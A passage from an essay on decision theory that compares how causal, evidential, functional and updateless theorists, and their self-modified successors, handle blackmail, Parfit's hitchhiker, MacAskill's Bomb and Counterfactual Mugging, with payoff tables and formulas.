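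Cooper and colleagues also prove that the approach can't work everywhere. If a dependant's behavior can jump as the agent's policy changes, then in some problems the best policy isn't ratifiable under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, thinks that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to choose the same act, and gives no credence to situations that can't arise under its policy. They show that they must also assume that instances randomise independently of each other.

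Their standard of success is evidential, as they acknowledge. In an appendix they consider a predictor who bases predictions on the agent's genes. Leaving aside any doubts about who she is, a causal theorist at any time after her birth would see no benefit in committing to take one box, whereas the *ex ante* value in their model favors it. An agent's original source code is much like its genes. If their method works in Retro Blackmail, it will give a causal theorist something that her own successor theory would not.

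### The simulation reply applied to Retro Blackmail

The application to Retro Blackmail is an extrapolation from these results, not one of the theorems. Suppose the researcher runs the original program once, up to and including a simulated demand, and deploys the virus if and only if the simulated program pays. The program has not installed the patch. The real program and the simulated one see the same things, and both care only about the real program's money. An agent that expects to pay divides its credence equally between being the simulation and being real. In millions of dollars:

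| Where the agent is | Credence | If it pays | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the simulation | 1/2 | −100 | 0 |
| In the real world | 1/2 | −100 | −150 |
| Average | | −100 | −75 |

In the simulation, paying causes the researcher to deploy the virus, and the real agent then pays the ransom. For an agent that expects to pay, refusing is therefore better by $25 million on average, so it would change its mind. An agent that expects to refuse should conclude that it is in the simulation if it sees a demand, because the real agent will never receive one. If it paid there, the researcher would deploy the virus against a real agent that refuses, at a cost of $150 million, so it sticks to refusing. For an agent that expects to pay with probability *p*, refusing is better by (150 − 100*p*)/(1 + *p*) million dollars, which is always positive, so refusing is the only ratifiable policy.

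This agent never switches to another decision theory. It doesn't need the patch, since it would refuse anyway, and it has no reason to spend $49 million to avoid it. It also doesn't knowingly make things worse by refusing, because for all it knows, it is the simulation, where refusing prevents the threat. If the example is sound, a causal theorist can get the functional theorist's payoff without giving up her own principle.

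The agent refuses only if it has substantial doubt about whether it is real. If it expects to pay and its credence in being the simulation is *s*, refusing gains 100*s* and costs 50(1 − *s*), so *s* must be more than one third. The real agent would have trouble finding evidence that it is real, such as details of the day's trading that the researcher couldn't have invented. *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017), which discusses a threat designed to exploit evidential reasoning, explains that if the agent could tell whether it was in the simulation, the simulation wouldn't serve its purpose. A researcher who left out the day's trading would learn only that the program refuses when it is unsure.

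The simulated program must also care about what happens to the real program, because if it cares only about itself, it has no reason to spare the real one a threat. Cooper and colleagues' model assumes that all instances share a single set of preferences. A program that wants its company's account to grow would fit that assumption, but one that wants money for "me, here, now" might not.

More seriously, the researcher may not need to simulate anything. If she can see from the code that the program follows CDT and that it is certain it is real, she can work out in a few lines that it will decline the patch and pay. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps the agent should identify with a prediction even without a simulation, because anything sure to act exactly as it does is functionally a copy of it. The agent would then have to give real credence to being a few lines of someone else's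 reasoning. Someone who already accepts that view of personal identity has a causal reason to refuse to pay. For anyone else, adopting these beliefs because they lead to good policies looks like a way of getting FDT's answers without accepting FDT's counterfactuals. The two approaches still differ in structure, since a functional theorist thinks her decision settles both the act and the prediction, while this agent thinks its decision settles only one of them and doesn't know which.

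In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that the right choice depends on whether the predictor simulates the person. He describes statistical methods of prediction that would be feasible today and accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, and argues that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. One-boxing is right by causal standards only when prediction is nearly perfect, which he thinks would require simulating the person's thoughts. He concludes that CDT gives the correct answer in both cases. Simulating a human being this way is unrealistic, but anyone with a program's code and a suitable computer can run it. By Neal's reasoning, a causal agent should refuse a blackmailer who has run its code and pay one who has only predicted its behavior from statistical patterns, so a blackmailer who understood this would avoid running the code.

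To guard against errors, she could also run three simulations and deploy the virus if at least two of them pay. An agent that expects to pay then has a credence of 3/4 that it is in a simulation, higher than with a single run. But if it is in one, the other two will pay whatever it does, so refusing achieves nothing. If it is real, refusing costs $50 million. Refusing is therefore worse by $12.5 million on average, and the agent pays. If she required all three simulations to pay, a single refusal would stop her, and refusing would be better by $62.5 million on average.

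Refusing is also ratifiable under the majority rule, because an agent that expects every instance to refuse gains nothing by paying. CDT with these beliefs therefore allows either policy, and whether the causal agent loses $100 million or nothing depends on which one it expects itself to follow. A functional theorist would compare the outcome if all the instances pay with the outcome if they all refuse, and would refuse.

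## An evidential decision theorist before and after the letter

An evidential decision theorist can handle Retro Blackmail if she acts before the demand arrives. Installing the patch is excellent evidence that the researcher's model of her original code installs it too, so she installs it, no matter how long ago the researcher stole the code. But EDT also recommends its own replacement in some problems, and the successor it recommends has a different weakness. Soares and Fallenstein devised another blackmail problem that exposes this weakness.

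### Evidential Blackmail

An AI agent that follows EDT has invested in a company whose chief executive is facing rumors. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will force him out and cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. She also predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million if it received a certain letter. She sends the letter if there is a scandal or the agent would pay, but not both. The letter explains this procedure and asks for the money, but doesn't reveal which of the two is true.

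The researcher threatens nothing, and she has no influence over the scandal. Before any letter arrives, the agent can compare a policy of paying with a policy of refusing:

| Policy | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; loses $150 million | Letter; loses $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | Letter; loses $150 million | No letter; loses nothing | $0.6 million |

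By evidential reasoning, refusing is better by $99.6 million, and the agent should pay up to that amount to bind itself to refuse. It should pay up to the same amount for a mail filter that deletes the letter unread. Yudkowsky and Soares find this attitude to information alarming. They think a rational agent should never expect learning something to make it worse off, yet an evidential theorist about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold.

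Once the agent has read the letter, only two of the four outcomes remain possible. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying is better news by $50 million, so it pays. It would now pay up to $50 million to avoid being turned into an agent that refuses, much as the causal agent in Retro Blackmail would pay to avoid the patch.

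A causal theorist refuses to pay, because paying leaves her $100 million worse off whatever probability she gives to the scandal. So after the letter arrives, CDT gives the answer that the evidential theorist would have bound herself to beforehand.

The letter works only if the researcher predicts very accurately, because scandals are so rare. If she sometimes makes mistakes, an agent that refuses may get the letter because she wrongly expected it to pay. If she is right 99% of the time, such an agent should put the chance of a scandal at only about 28% after reading the letter. Refusing then has an expected loss of about $43 million, so EDT recommends refusing. The agent pays only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time.

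A variant about termites works with a much less accurate predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares call it XOR Blackmail, after the logician's term for "exactly one of two". A homeowner has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. Since the damage is a thousand times the payment, an evidential theorist will pay for even a small drop in the probability of termites, and a predictor who was right 52% of the time could get her to pay. She loses less than the trading agent does. Against a perfect predictor, a policy of paying costs her $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing costs $10,000. But anyone with the right reputation can send her such letters, and Arbital describes an imagined case in which evidential agents wander the world being exploited.

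David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right, but that Newcomb's problem, the case he relied on, doesn't show it, because rivals such as FDT agree with EDT there. The letter is a better test, because FDT and CDT both recommend refusing to pay. Causal and functional theorists still disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. A causal theorist thinks the letter would still have come, while a functional theorist thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment, so with termites in the house there would have been no letter.

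### Parfit's hitchhiker

Evidential and causal theorists both do badly in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A selfish driver offers to take her to town if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to the driver. The driver can't enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

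In town, a causal theorist sees nothing to gain by paying. An evidential theorist agrees because she already knows she is safe. According to Arbital, if she saw herself refuse, she would conclude that the driver had misread her face, not that she was still in the desert. Since neither theorist can honestly promise to pay, the driver nearly always leaves them both behind. Hitchhikers who would pay lose an average of $10,990 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), while those who wouldn't lose an average of $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000).

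Either theorist can save herself by becoming someone who pays, if she does it in the desert before the driver has looked at her. A switch in town comes too late for this driver. She would then pay any driver she met in future, but when she switches, handing over $1,000 is a loss by both theories, so the rule she adopts makes an exception for the debt she already has.

Causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether the hitchhiker should become a payer after the driver has looked at her and made up his mind, but before he has told her. Suppose his 99% accuracy extends to any change of rule she is about to make. A causal theorist won't become a payer now, because his decision is already fixed. The change would cost her $1,000 if he has decided to take her and gain her nothing if he hasn't. For an evidential theorist, becoming a payer is still evidence that he saw an honest face. She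 compares the same averages as before, $990,000 if she switches and $10,990 if she doesn't, and switches.

### What EDT's successor inherits

Soares and Fallenstein don't work out which rule EDT would choose to replace itself with. They remark only that EDT suffers from "similar instability under self-modification, for similar reasons" to CDT. Their recipe for CDT's successor can be adapted, though, by having the agent rank policies by conditional probability instead of by causal effect:

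$$\pi_t=\underset{\pi}{\mathrm{argmax}}\sum_j P\big(o_j \mid \mathrm{Policy}_{\geq t}=\pi,\;x_t\big)\,U(o_j)$$

This is the formula for son-of-CDT without the "do" operator. An evidential theorist therefore counts anything that her adopting a rule is evidence about, including the behavior of a twin who already exists or a model built from old code. But the formula still conditions on *x*ₜ, what she had observed by the time of the switch, so she gives no weight to possibilities she had ruled out by then. Her successor's cut-off depends on what she knew at the switch, whereas the distinctive cut-off of son-of-CDT depends on what the switch could causally affect.

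The table applies both formulas to the problems discussed so far, assuming that the predictors are almost perfect and the twins are identical. Its entries are inferences from the formulas, not results that Soares and Fallenstein state.

| Situation when the agent switches | CDT's successor | EDT's successor |
|---|---|---|
| A twin already exists; she doesn't know its move | Defects | Cooperates |
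| She has seen the twin's move | Defects | Defects |
| A retro-blackmailer has her original code; no demand has come | Pays | Refuses |
| The retro-blackmailer's demand has come | Pays | Pays |
| The driver has decided; she doesn't know what | Keeps the $1,000 | Pays |
| She is in town | Keeps the $1,000 | Keeps the $1,000 |
| The researcher has decided whether to send the letter about the scandal; she doesn't know | Refuses | Refuses |
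| She has read the letter about the scandal | Refuses | Pays |

In the first six rows, EDT's successor does at least as well as son-of-CDT, because son-of-CDT has both the informational and the causal cut-off.

In the last row, though, ignoring correlations protects the causal theorist. The scandal and the agent's willingness to pay are independent until the letter arrives. Whether it is sent depends on both, so learning that it has come makes them correlated. In the same way, if a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is on, you can't infer one switch's position from the other's until you see whether the lamp is lit. An evidential theorist who changes her rule after reading the letter builds this artificial correlation into her new rule, so she will pay this researcher but refuse to pay for any similar letter that arrives later.

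Soares and Fallenstein's phrase "for similar reasons" is therefore accurate about the instability but could mislead readers about the successors. The agent's optimization target drifts under both theories, but a causal theorist's target can drift merely because time passes, whereas an evidential theorist's changes only when she gets new evidence. An evidential theorist could leave the researcher's letter unopened on her desk for a year, without knowing what it was, and still choose to become someone who refuses.

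A commenter on the post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* takes a similar view of the cut-off, that an agent should make itself updateless relative to the probabilities it has when it makes the change, and so keep every update it made before then. On this view, how much the successor gets wrong depends on how much the agent had learned before switching. An agent that switched before learning anything would have a fully updateless successor.

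The switch also fixes whose behavior the successor treats as connected to its own. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that son-of-EDT tries to benefit those with whom its parent's decision correlated at the time of the self-modification, and doesn't cooperate with people merely because its own decisions have come to correlate with theirs. Suppose two similar evidential theorists each adopt a rule of helping the other, and their characters then diverge over ten years. One helping is no longer evidence that the other will, but both go on helping, because adopting the rule was good evidence ten years earlier that the other would adopt it too. A stranger who comes to resemble one of them in the meantime gets no help, unless adopting the rule was already evidence about what the stranger would do.

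Finnveden adds that the successor will look for evidence about whom its parent correlated with and change whom it tries to benefit accordingly. It therefore keeps learning after the switch, but uses what it learns to apply its rule rather than to choose a new one.

### The defence from self-knowledge

Some evidential theorists deny that their theory makes such errors. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge will usually not manage the news. An example from Arbital shows how the argument works. Suppose that toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, makes people fonder of cats, so that someone who sees you pet a cat should think you 10% more likely to have it. A vet has certified that the cat in front of you is free of the parasite. Under EDT, it seems you shouldn't pet it, because petting would be bad news about your health.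 But if the parasite affects your choice only by making you fond of cats, and you can feel how fond you are, you already have the bad news, and petting the cat adds nothing to it. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the urge, or "tickle", that the agent notices in herself.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the defence doesn't help against the letter, and that an evidential theorist with perfect self-knowledge would still pay. They also reject a related remedy, ratification, under which an agent may choose only acts that still look best supposing she has decided on them. In their view, the only way to stop her from paying is to make her certain that she won't, because she can't condition on an act she gives probability zero. Following Joyce, they object that a theory doesn't qualify as the correct account of rational choice if someone else must first find the right act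 and convince the agent that she will choose it.

Whether their reply succeeds depends on what the researcher's prediction is based on. Suppose it is based on an inclination that the agent can observe in itself and can still act against. If the agent has the letter and notices an inclination to pay, it can infer that there is no scandal. Refusing would then be no evidence of a scandal, so it should refuse. If it notices an inclination to refuse, it can infer that there is a scandal and that paying won't help. The agent refuses in both cases, so the tickle defence works.

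But Soares and Fallenstein's researcher predicts the act without error. If the agent notices an inclination to pay and then refuses, the researcher will have foreseen the refusal, and there is a scandal. The defence fails whenever the researcher knows something about the agent's final act that the agent can't discover by introspection. A researcher who has the agent's code plausibly does, because she can run the program to the end while the agent is still deliberating.

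In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that an adequate model of rational deliberation can break the correlation between act and state in Newcomb's problem, though he calls his proposal modest. If he is right, an evidential agent who deliberates this way takes both boxes, so EDT loses its high payoff there. By the same reasoning, the agent would defect against an old twin, because once it knew its own inclination, its final move would give it no further evidence about the twin's. An agent will also have gained some self-knowledge by the time it switches. With enough of it, an evidential theorist would see no more reason than a causal theorist to install the patch in Retro Blackmail, and the informational cut-off would fall in the same place as the causal one.

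Some kinds of self-knowledge can lead an evidential theorist to choose worse. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her and that she will end up $900 poorer. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief about herself. Similarly, an evidential theorist who was sure that she would abandon EDT only if something had damaged her brain would count the switch as bad news, and might keep a rule that costs her money.

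Treutlein defends EDT by appealing to the agent's ignorance instead of its self-knowledge, since an agent that might be a simulation reasons in a "more updateless" way. In Evidential Blackmail, suppose the researcher always runs one simulation in which the letter arrives, and the real and simulated agents both care only about the real agent's money. Suppose also that the agent divides its credence among situations in proportion to the expected number of its copies reading the letter in each. Its expected loss is then about $100.1 million if it pays and about $1.2 million if it refuses. It therefore refuses without having committed itself in advance, because the simulated agent would see the letter even if there were no scandal. A researcher who predicted the agent without simulating it would still get her $100 million.

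## A visible bomb and the rule against making things worse

The measure of a successor so far has been how much its followers earn. But a causal decision theorist also values the rule Don't Make Things Worse, and she might not want a successor that makes her richer by having her break it. The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which breaking the rule has a horrible result. He presented it as an objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), but some followers of son-of-CDT would make the same choice as followers of FDT.

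### A choice between $100 and a bomb

In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her, put the bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one, and otherwise left the left box empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. According to a note, the predictor expected her to take the right box and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

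Causal and evidential theorists pay the $100, but a functional theorist takes the left box, which contains the bomb. She reasons that if her decision function output "left", the simulation would have taken the left box too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. MacAskill finds this much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

He bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the utility each action would give her should choose the action that gives her the most. He answers the complaint that nobody should be completely certain about the world by replying that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty.

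Guaranteed Payoffs is narrower than Don't Make Things Worse. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist knows that taking box B alone leaves her $1,000 worse off whatever it holds, so under Don't Make Things Worse, as she understands it, she should take both boxes. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, because she doesn't know what box B holds. Evidential theorists can therefore accept Guaranteed Payoffs and still take one box, so MacAskill can use it against FDT without first settling Newcomb's problem. But not everyone accepts Guaranteed Payoffs. Anyone who thinks it rational for Parfit's hitchhiker to pay the driver once she is safely in town must reject it, because she knows by then that paying will cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

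### What a causal theorist would have agreed to beforehand

Before the predictor runs the simulation, CDT gives different advice. Let *V* be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. She compares a rule of taking the left box even if she sees a bomb in it with a rule of paying for the right box if she sees one:

$$\text{expected loss (left)}=10^{-24}\,V \qquad\quad \text{expected loss (right)}\approx \$100$$

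She should bind herself to the left box unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. If she values it at $10 million, the rule has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷. People accept a far greater risk of death when they drive across town to save $100.

Son-of-CDT therefore takes the bomb if the agent switched early enough to affect the simulation, and pays the $100 if she switched later. As with the two sisters who switched a year apart, two agents could see the same bomb and read the same note, yet one would burn to death and the other would lose $100. If the predictor died before the agent was born, she couldn't have switched early enough, so son-of-CDT always pays the $100.

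A commenter on MacAskill's post noticed that the original case is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, the best rule is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when it isn't. The simulation then takes the left box, so the predictor almost never plants a bomb, and an agent who sees one anyway can pay the $100 and live. FDT and son-of-CDT would both recommend this rule. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor asked what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. It also replaces the $100 with a harmless glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, which is a more sensible penalty because the agent has nobody left to pay.

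If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent might be the simulation. How likely that is depends on what she expects to do, though some defenders of FDT say she almost certainly is the simulation. Suppose she cares only about the real agent, and divides her credence between being real and being simulated in proportion to how often she expects each to see a bomb. If she expects to take the right box, the real agent will almost certainly see a bomb too, so she is about equally likely to be either. Taking the left box would then save the real agent $100 if she is the simulation, but kill her if she is real, so she takes the right box and pays. If she expects to take the left box, the real agent will almost never see a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation. Taking the right box would then cause the predictor to put a bomb in the left box, which the real agent would take, so she sticks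 with the left box. CDT combined with these beliefs therefore permits either policy.

An agent who cares only about *herself*, whichever copy she is, has no such reason to take the left box. As the same commenter observed, her choice doesn't matter to her if she is the simulation, and taking the left box kills her if she is real. UDT can't represent her preferences, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another commenter replied that even she would bind herself to the left box before opening her eyes. The first agreed, but thought that if she hadn't bound herself, she could rationally take the right box.

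### Newcomb's problem with the boxes open

A transparent version of Newcomb's problem produces the same conflict with less at stake. In Drescher's version, the predictor considered only what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, so the best policy was to take both whenever B was empty. Suppose instead that the predictor fills B only if it predicts that the agent will take B alone *whether or not it is full*, and that it is wrong 1% of the time. Before the prediction, the figures are the same as in the ordinary problem, so a causal theorist adopts the rule of always taking B alone. In 99% of cases, she sees $1,000,000 in B and leaves the other $1,000 behind. In the other 1%, she sees that B is empty, takes it anyway, and gets nothing.

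In Bomb, she breaks Don't Make Things Worse once in a trillion trillion times and dies. Here she breaks it every time and loses $1,000. The first violation could be excused because it is so rare, and the second because she loses only $1,000. Neither excuse applies to a case that a critic of FDT proposed in 2026. A predictor simulates people who are in a deep sleep and wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no further benefit. It is right 99.9% of the time. A causal theorist who can choose her rule before falling asleep should become someone who will cut off her leg, unless losing it would destroy about 99.9% of the value of waking up. She will then almost certainly wake up, live for thirty years, and cut off her leg.

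### The charge that son-of-CDT is the worst of both worlds

In the November 2019 discussion under Shlegeris's post, the FDT advocate who described the twenty-year-old voter called son-of-CDT "in a sense the worst of both worlds". It earns less than FDT because it ignores old correlations, and it no longer follows the principle Don't Make Things Worse, which the advocate saw as CDT's appeal. A causal theorist who is going to give up that principle anyway might as well adopt UDT and collect all the money.

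The table gives expected results before the prediction, assuming the predictor can foresee any later switch and the agent values her life at $10 million.

| Rule | On seeing the bomb | Expected loss in Bomb | Expected payoff in transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays $100 | $100 | $11,000 |
| Son-of-CDT, adopted before the prediction | Takes the bomb | Almost nothing | $990,000 |
| Son-of-CDT, adopted after the prediction | Pays $100 | $100 | $11,000 |
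| FDT | Takes the bomb | Almost nothing | $990,000 |

Son-of-CDT keeps one of the two benefits in each problem. An agent who switched before the prediction was made gives up the principle but gets the better odds, while one who switched afterward keeps the principle but does no better than a causal theorist. The charge that she loses both is fairer over a whole life, in which she will probably face some predictions made before she switched and some made after. She will then have earned less than a follower of FDT and will still have broken the principle at times.

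She also has a reason not to adopt UDT. Son-of-CDT breaks the principle only where, when she switches, being disposed to break it causes her to do better. UDT would also have her break it for predictors who made their predictions before she switches. By her own reckoning, she would be agreeing to give up $1,000, or her life, for nothing.

The two sides also disagree about what "earns less" means. A participant who leaned towards CDT pointed out that son-of-CDT is by definition the rule whose adoption causes the greatest expected gain, so it can earn less only if expectations are calculated some other way. The advocate proposed comparing actual average winnings instead. The first participant objected that even FDT judges decisions by their expected value, and that a gambler who wins a foolish bet hasn't decided more rationally than one who loses a good bet.

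### Decisions and commitments

The same CDT-leaning participant denied that breaking Don't Make Things Worse later is a reason not to switch now. That principle concerns decisions. A different principle would forbid committing to any policy that will sometimes lead to decisions certain to make things worse. The participant found the first principle strongly intuitive and the second hardly intuitive at all, and thought that one had to choose between them. The two conflict in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. Declining to become a one-boxer is certain to cost the agent $999,000, so the first principle forbids her to decline, but the second forbids her to become one.

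The participant imagined a box that contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects you to open it and a bomb otherwise. The predictor is wrong about once in a trillion times. You can see that the box holds a bomb, and you have a family waiting at home. The participant thought that opening the box would be deeply irrational, but that it might have been sensible to take a pill beforehand that turned you into someone who would open it.

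MacAskill builds this distinction into a theory he calls global CDT, which applies the causal standard separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might evaluate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the right act may be to defect even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He denies that this is a contradiction, because the cooperator's act is irrational but the disposition that produced it is rational. A causal theorist can describe the early switcher in Bomb the same way.

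A third participant in the 2019 discussion doubted that the intuition behind the principle is so precise. The principle could instead be worded "if a decision would definitely make things worse, taking it is not good policy", or "a rational person would not take it". Both versions sound about as plausible as the original until one considers Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist has to reject the version about policy, so she can't claim that the intuition fully supports the version about decisions. This is a reasonable point against treating the principle as decisive, but it does little to help FDT, because a functional theorist has to reject the original version.

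### From single acts to sequences

The single-act principle says that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed argues that a causal theorist can't apply this principle only to single decisions without losing her reason for holding it, because whatever supports it also supports a principle about sequences. The sequence principle says that you should not make a series of choices if you know in advance that some identifiable alternative series would leave you better off. Ahmed then describes a case in which CDT violates the sequence principle, and concludes that the single-act principle is "completely unmotivated". Schwarz presents this argument and responds to it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

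In a case called Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Sequence of choices | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
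|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, then bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When the agent bets, she trusts the predictor and bets that the prediction was right. She can foresee this when choosing boxes, so under CDT she takes one box if she thinks the predictor expected that, and both if she thinks the predictor expected both. She therefore follows the first or the third sequence. But whatever the prediction was, the fourth pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third.

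Schwarz replies that the single-act principle holds because you should do as well as you can in your present situation. You control only your present choice, and should treat your future choices like those of another person. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Similarly, an agent choosing boxes can't bring about the fourth sequence, because she will later bet on the predictor whatever she now prefers. On this view, the reason for the single-act principle also explains why the principle about sequences fails.

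He admits that the result is odd. CDT's advice depends on whether the agent makes the two choices together or separately, even if she learns nothing relevant in between. In the version of CDT he favors, she takes one box and bets on the predictor, knowing that the opposite choice both times would have paid more.

Switching to a successor gives her some control over her later choices, whereas Schwarz's reply assumes she has none. Suppose she adopts a rule for both stages before a nearly perfect predictor examines her. The four sequences are then worth about $125, $75, $25 and −$25, so she adopts the first. This is one of the sequences that Ahmed's principle forbids, but she has a good causal reason to choose it, because if she had adopted the fourth, the predictor would have left the box empty and she would have lost her bet. If she could instead choose a whole sequence after the prediction,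 when she can no longer affect it, she would reject both the first and the third.

So Schwarz's appeal to control can justify applying the principle to the switch itself, and an early switch satisfies it. The agent doesn't break the principle later if, as Schwarz thinks, binding has turned her into an automaton. But if she still deliberates in front of the bomb and could take the right-hand box, her choice is irrational by the standard she used when she switched. A causal theorist can accept that and still approve of the switch, but she can't claim that her successor has kept the principle.

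### Judging Bomb by its own odds

In Schwarz's own objection to FDT, you stand to lose much less than your life. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, which Schwarz calls "insane". He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

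Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better. Among people already facing the blackmailer, followers of CDT do better. Followers of FDT may do better if we also count how rarely they are blackmailed, and Schwarz agrees that counting this makes sense when the difference results from their own dispositions. An engineer who wanted to build an agent that does well over its lifetime would count it.

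But FDT's advice can also depend on things that the agent's disposition can't affect. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A causal theorist with the same father would stay childless and be happier. So would a follower of son-of-CDT, because his father's choice came before any switch he could make. The same cut-off loses money against old twins. An advocate of FDT can reply that most men whose fathers would have chosen childlessness were never born, so the dispute is again about whom to count.

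Schwarz adds that FDT can't rely on the ordinary meaning of "if". When a box is visibly empty, we would naturally say that taking it gets you an empty box. FDT recommends refusing blackmail because of what happens in cases where no demand arrives, so there is nothing to refuse. Similarly, in Bomb, almost all the value FDT assigns to taking a visible bomb comes from situations in which there is no bomb to see.

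Abram Demski, who worked on the tiling theorems, thinks this consequence is correct. In comments on MacAskill's post, he points out that, as Bomb is described, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that people who would take the left box do better than people who would take the right. Someone who would take the left box but objects after seeing the bomb is like a gambler who loses a bet at those odds and complains that it no longer looks rational. Demski thinks that a decision problem should specify clearly how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do over that whole process. In a game with one player, FDT picks the strategy that is best from the start, while CDT requires each choice to be best from the point at which the player makes it.

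MacAskill objects that earlier probabilities are sometimes the wrong ones to use. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then you tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argues that avocado is the better choice by your old beliefs, but you should obviously have the hummus. Demski replies that we should use the old beliefs to judge policies, and that "have whichever I turn out to like" beats "have avocado regardless". In most problems, following the best policy leads to the same choices as learning from experience, but it doesn't in cases like Bomb, where a predictor responds to what the agent would do after seeing something.

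The comparison with the gambler is imperfect because a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back, whereas the agent can still pay $100 and live. She is more like a gambler who has lost but could leave without paying. The odds show that it was worth being someone who wouldn't leave, and a causal theorist who could have switched in time agrees. But they don't show that choosing the bomb is rational now, unless the best policy also determines which acts are rational.

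Defenders of FDT have given different reasons for thinking that it does. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence from August 2025, relies on the idea that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure, and holds that one-boxing must then be the answer to Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists can accept the dependence and still disagree, by saying that an agent should consider only what her act will cause.

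The July 2026 post on commitment tries to avoid the dispute. Its author thinks FDT is closer to the truth, but suggests that people who find FDT's advice absurd treat it as a theory of commitment. On this account, decision theory is about which choices are rational, while commitment theory is about how we should force our future selves to be irrational. The agent in front of the bomb weeps and reaches for the right-hand box, but takes the left one out of loyalty to her past self. A causal theorist who approves of switching early can accept nearly all of this.

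She would still object to the timing. The post recommends committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier, and presents this as good by definition. It isn't good by causal standards, because if the predictor ran the simulation yesterday, committing today to take a visible bomb can only lead to the agent's death. The post replies in a footnote that before people commit, nobody has been predicting them accurately enough for this to matter. That is plausible for humans, but it doesn't help an agent in Bomb who committed after the predictor died.

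## An agent that fixes its policy before it learns anything

A causal theorist's commitments don't cover anything that happened before she made them. Followers of updateless decision theory (UDT) have no such cutoff, because they always rank policies by the probabilities they started with. UDT therefore seems to need no successor. The clearest example of what its followers give up is a problem in which they hand over money and get nothing in return.

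### Paying when the coin lands tails

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines that Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what anyone would do, visits an agent. Omega has tossed a fair coin that landed tails, so it asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she is someone who would pay on tails. She hears about the game only now and will never play it again. For readers who think the universe splits into many branches, Nesov adds that the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so practically no copy of her collects the prize.

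Judged from before the toss, the two policies are worth:

$$EU(\text{pay})=\tfrac12(-\$100)+\tfrac12(\$10{,}000)=\$4{,}950 \qquad\quad EU(\text{refuse})=\$0$$

If Omega predicts payers and refusers with the same accuracy *a*, paying is the better policy whenever *a* is above 0.505.

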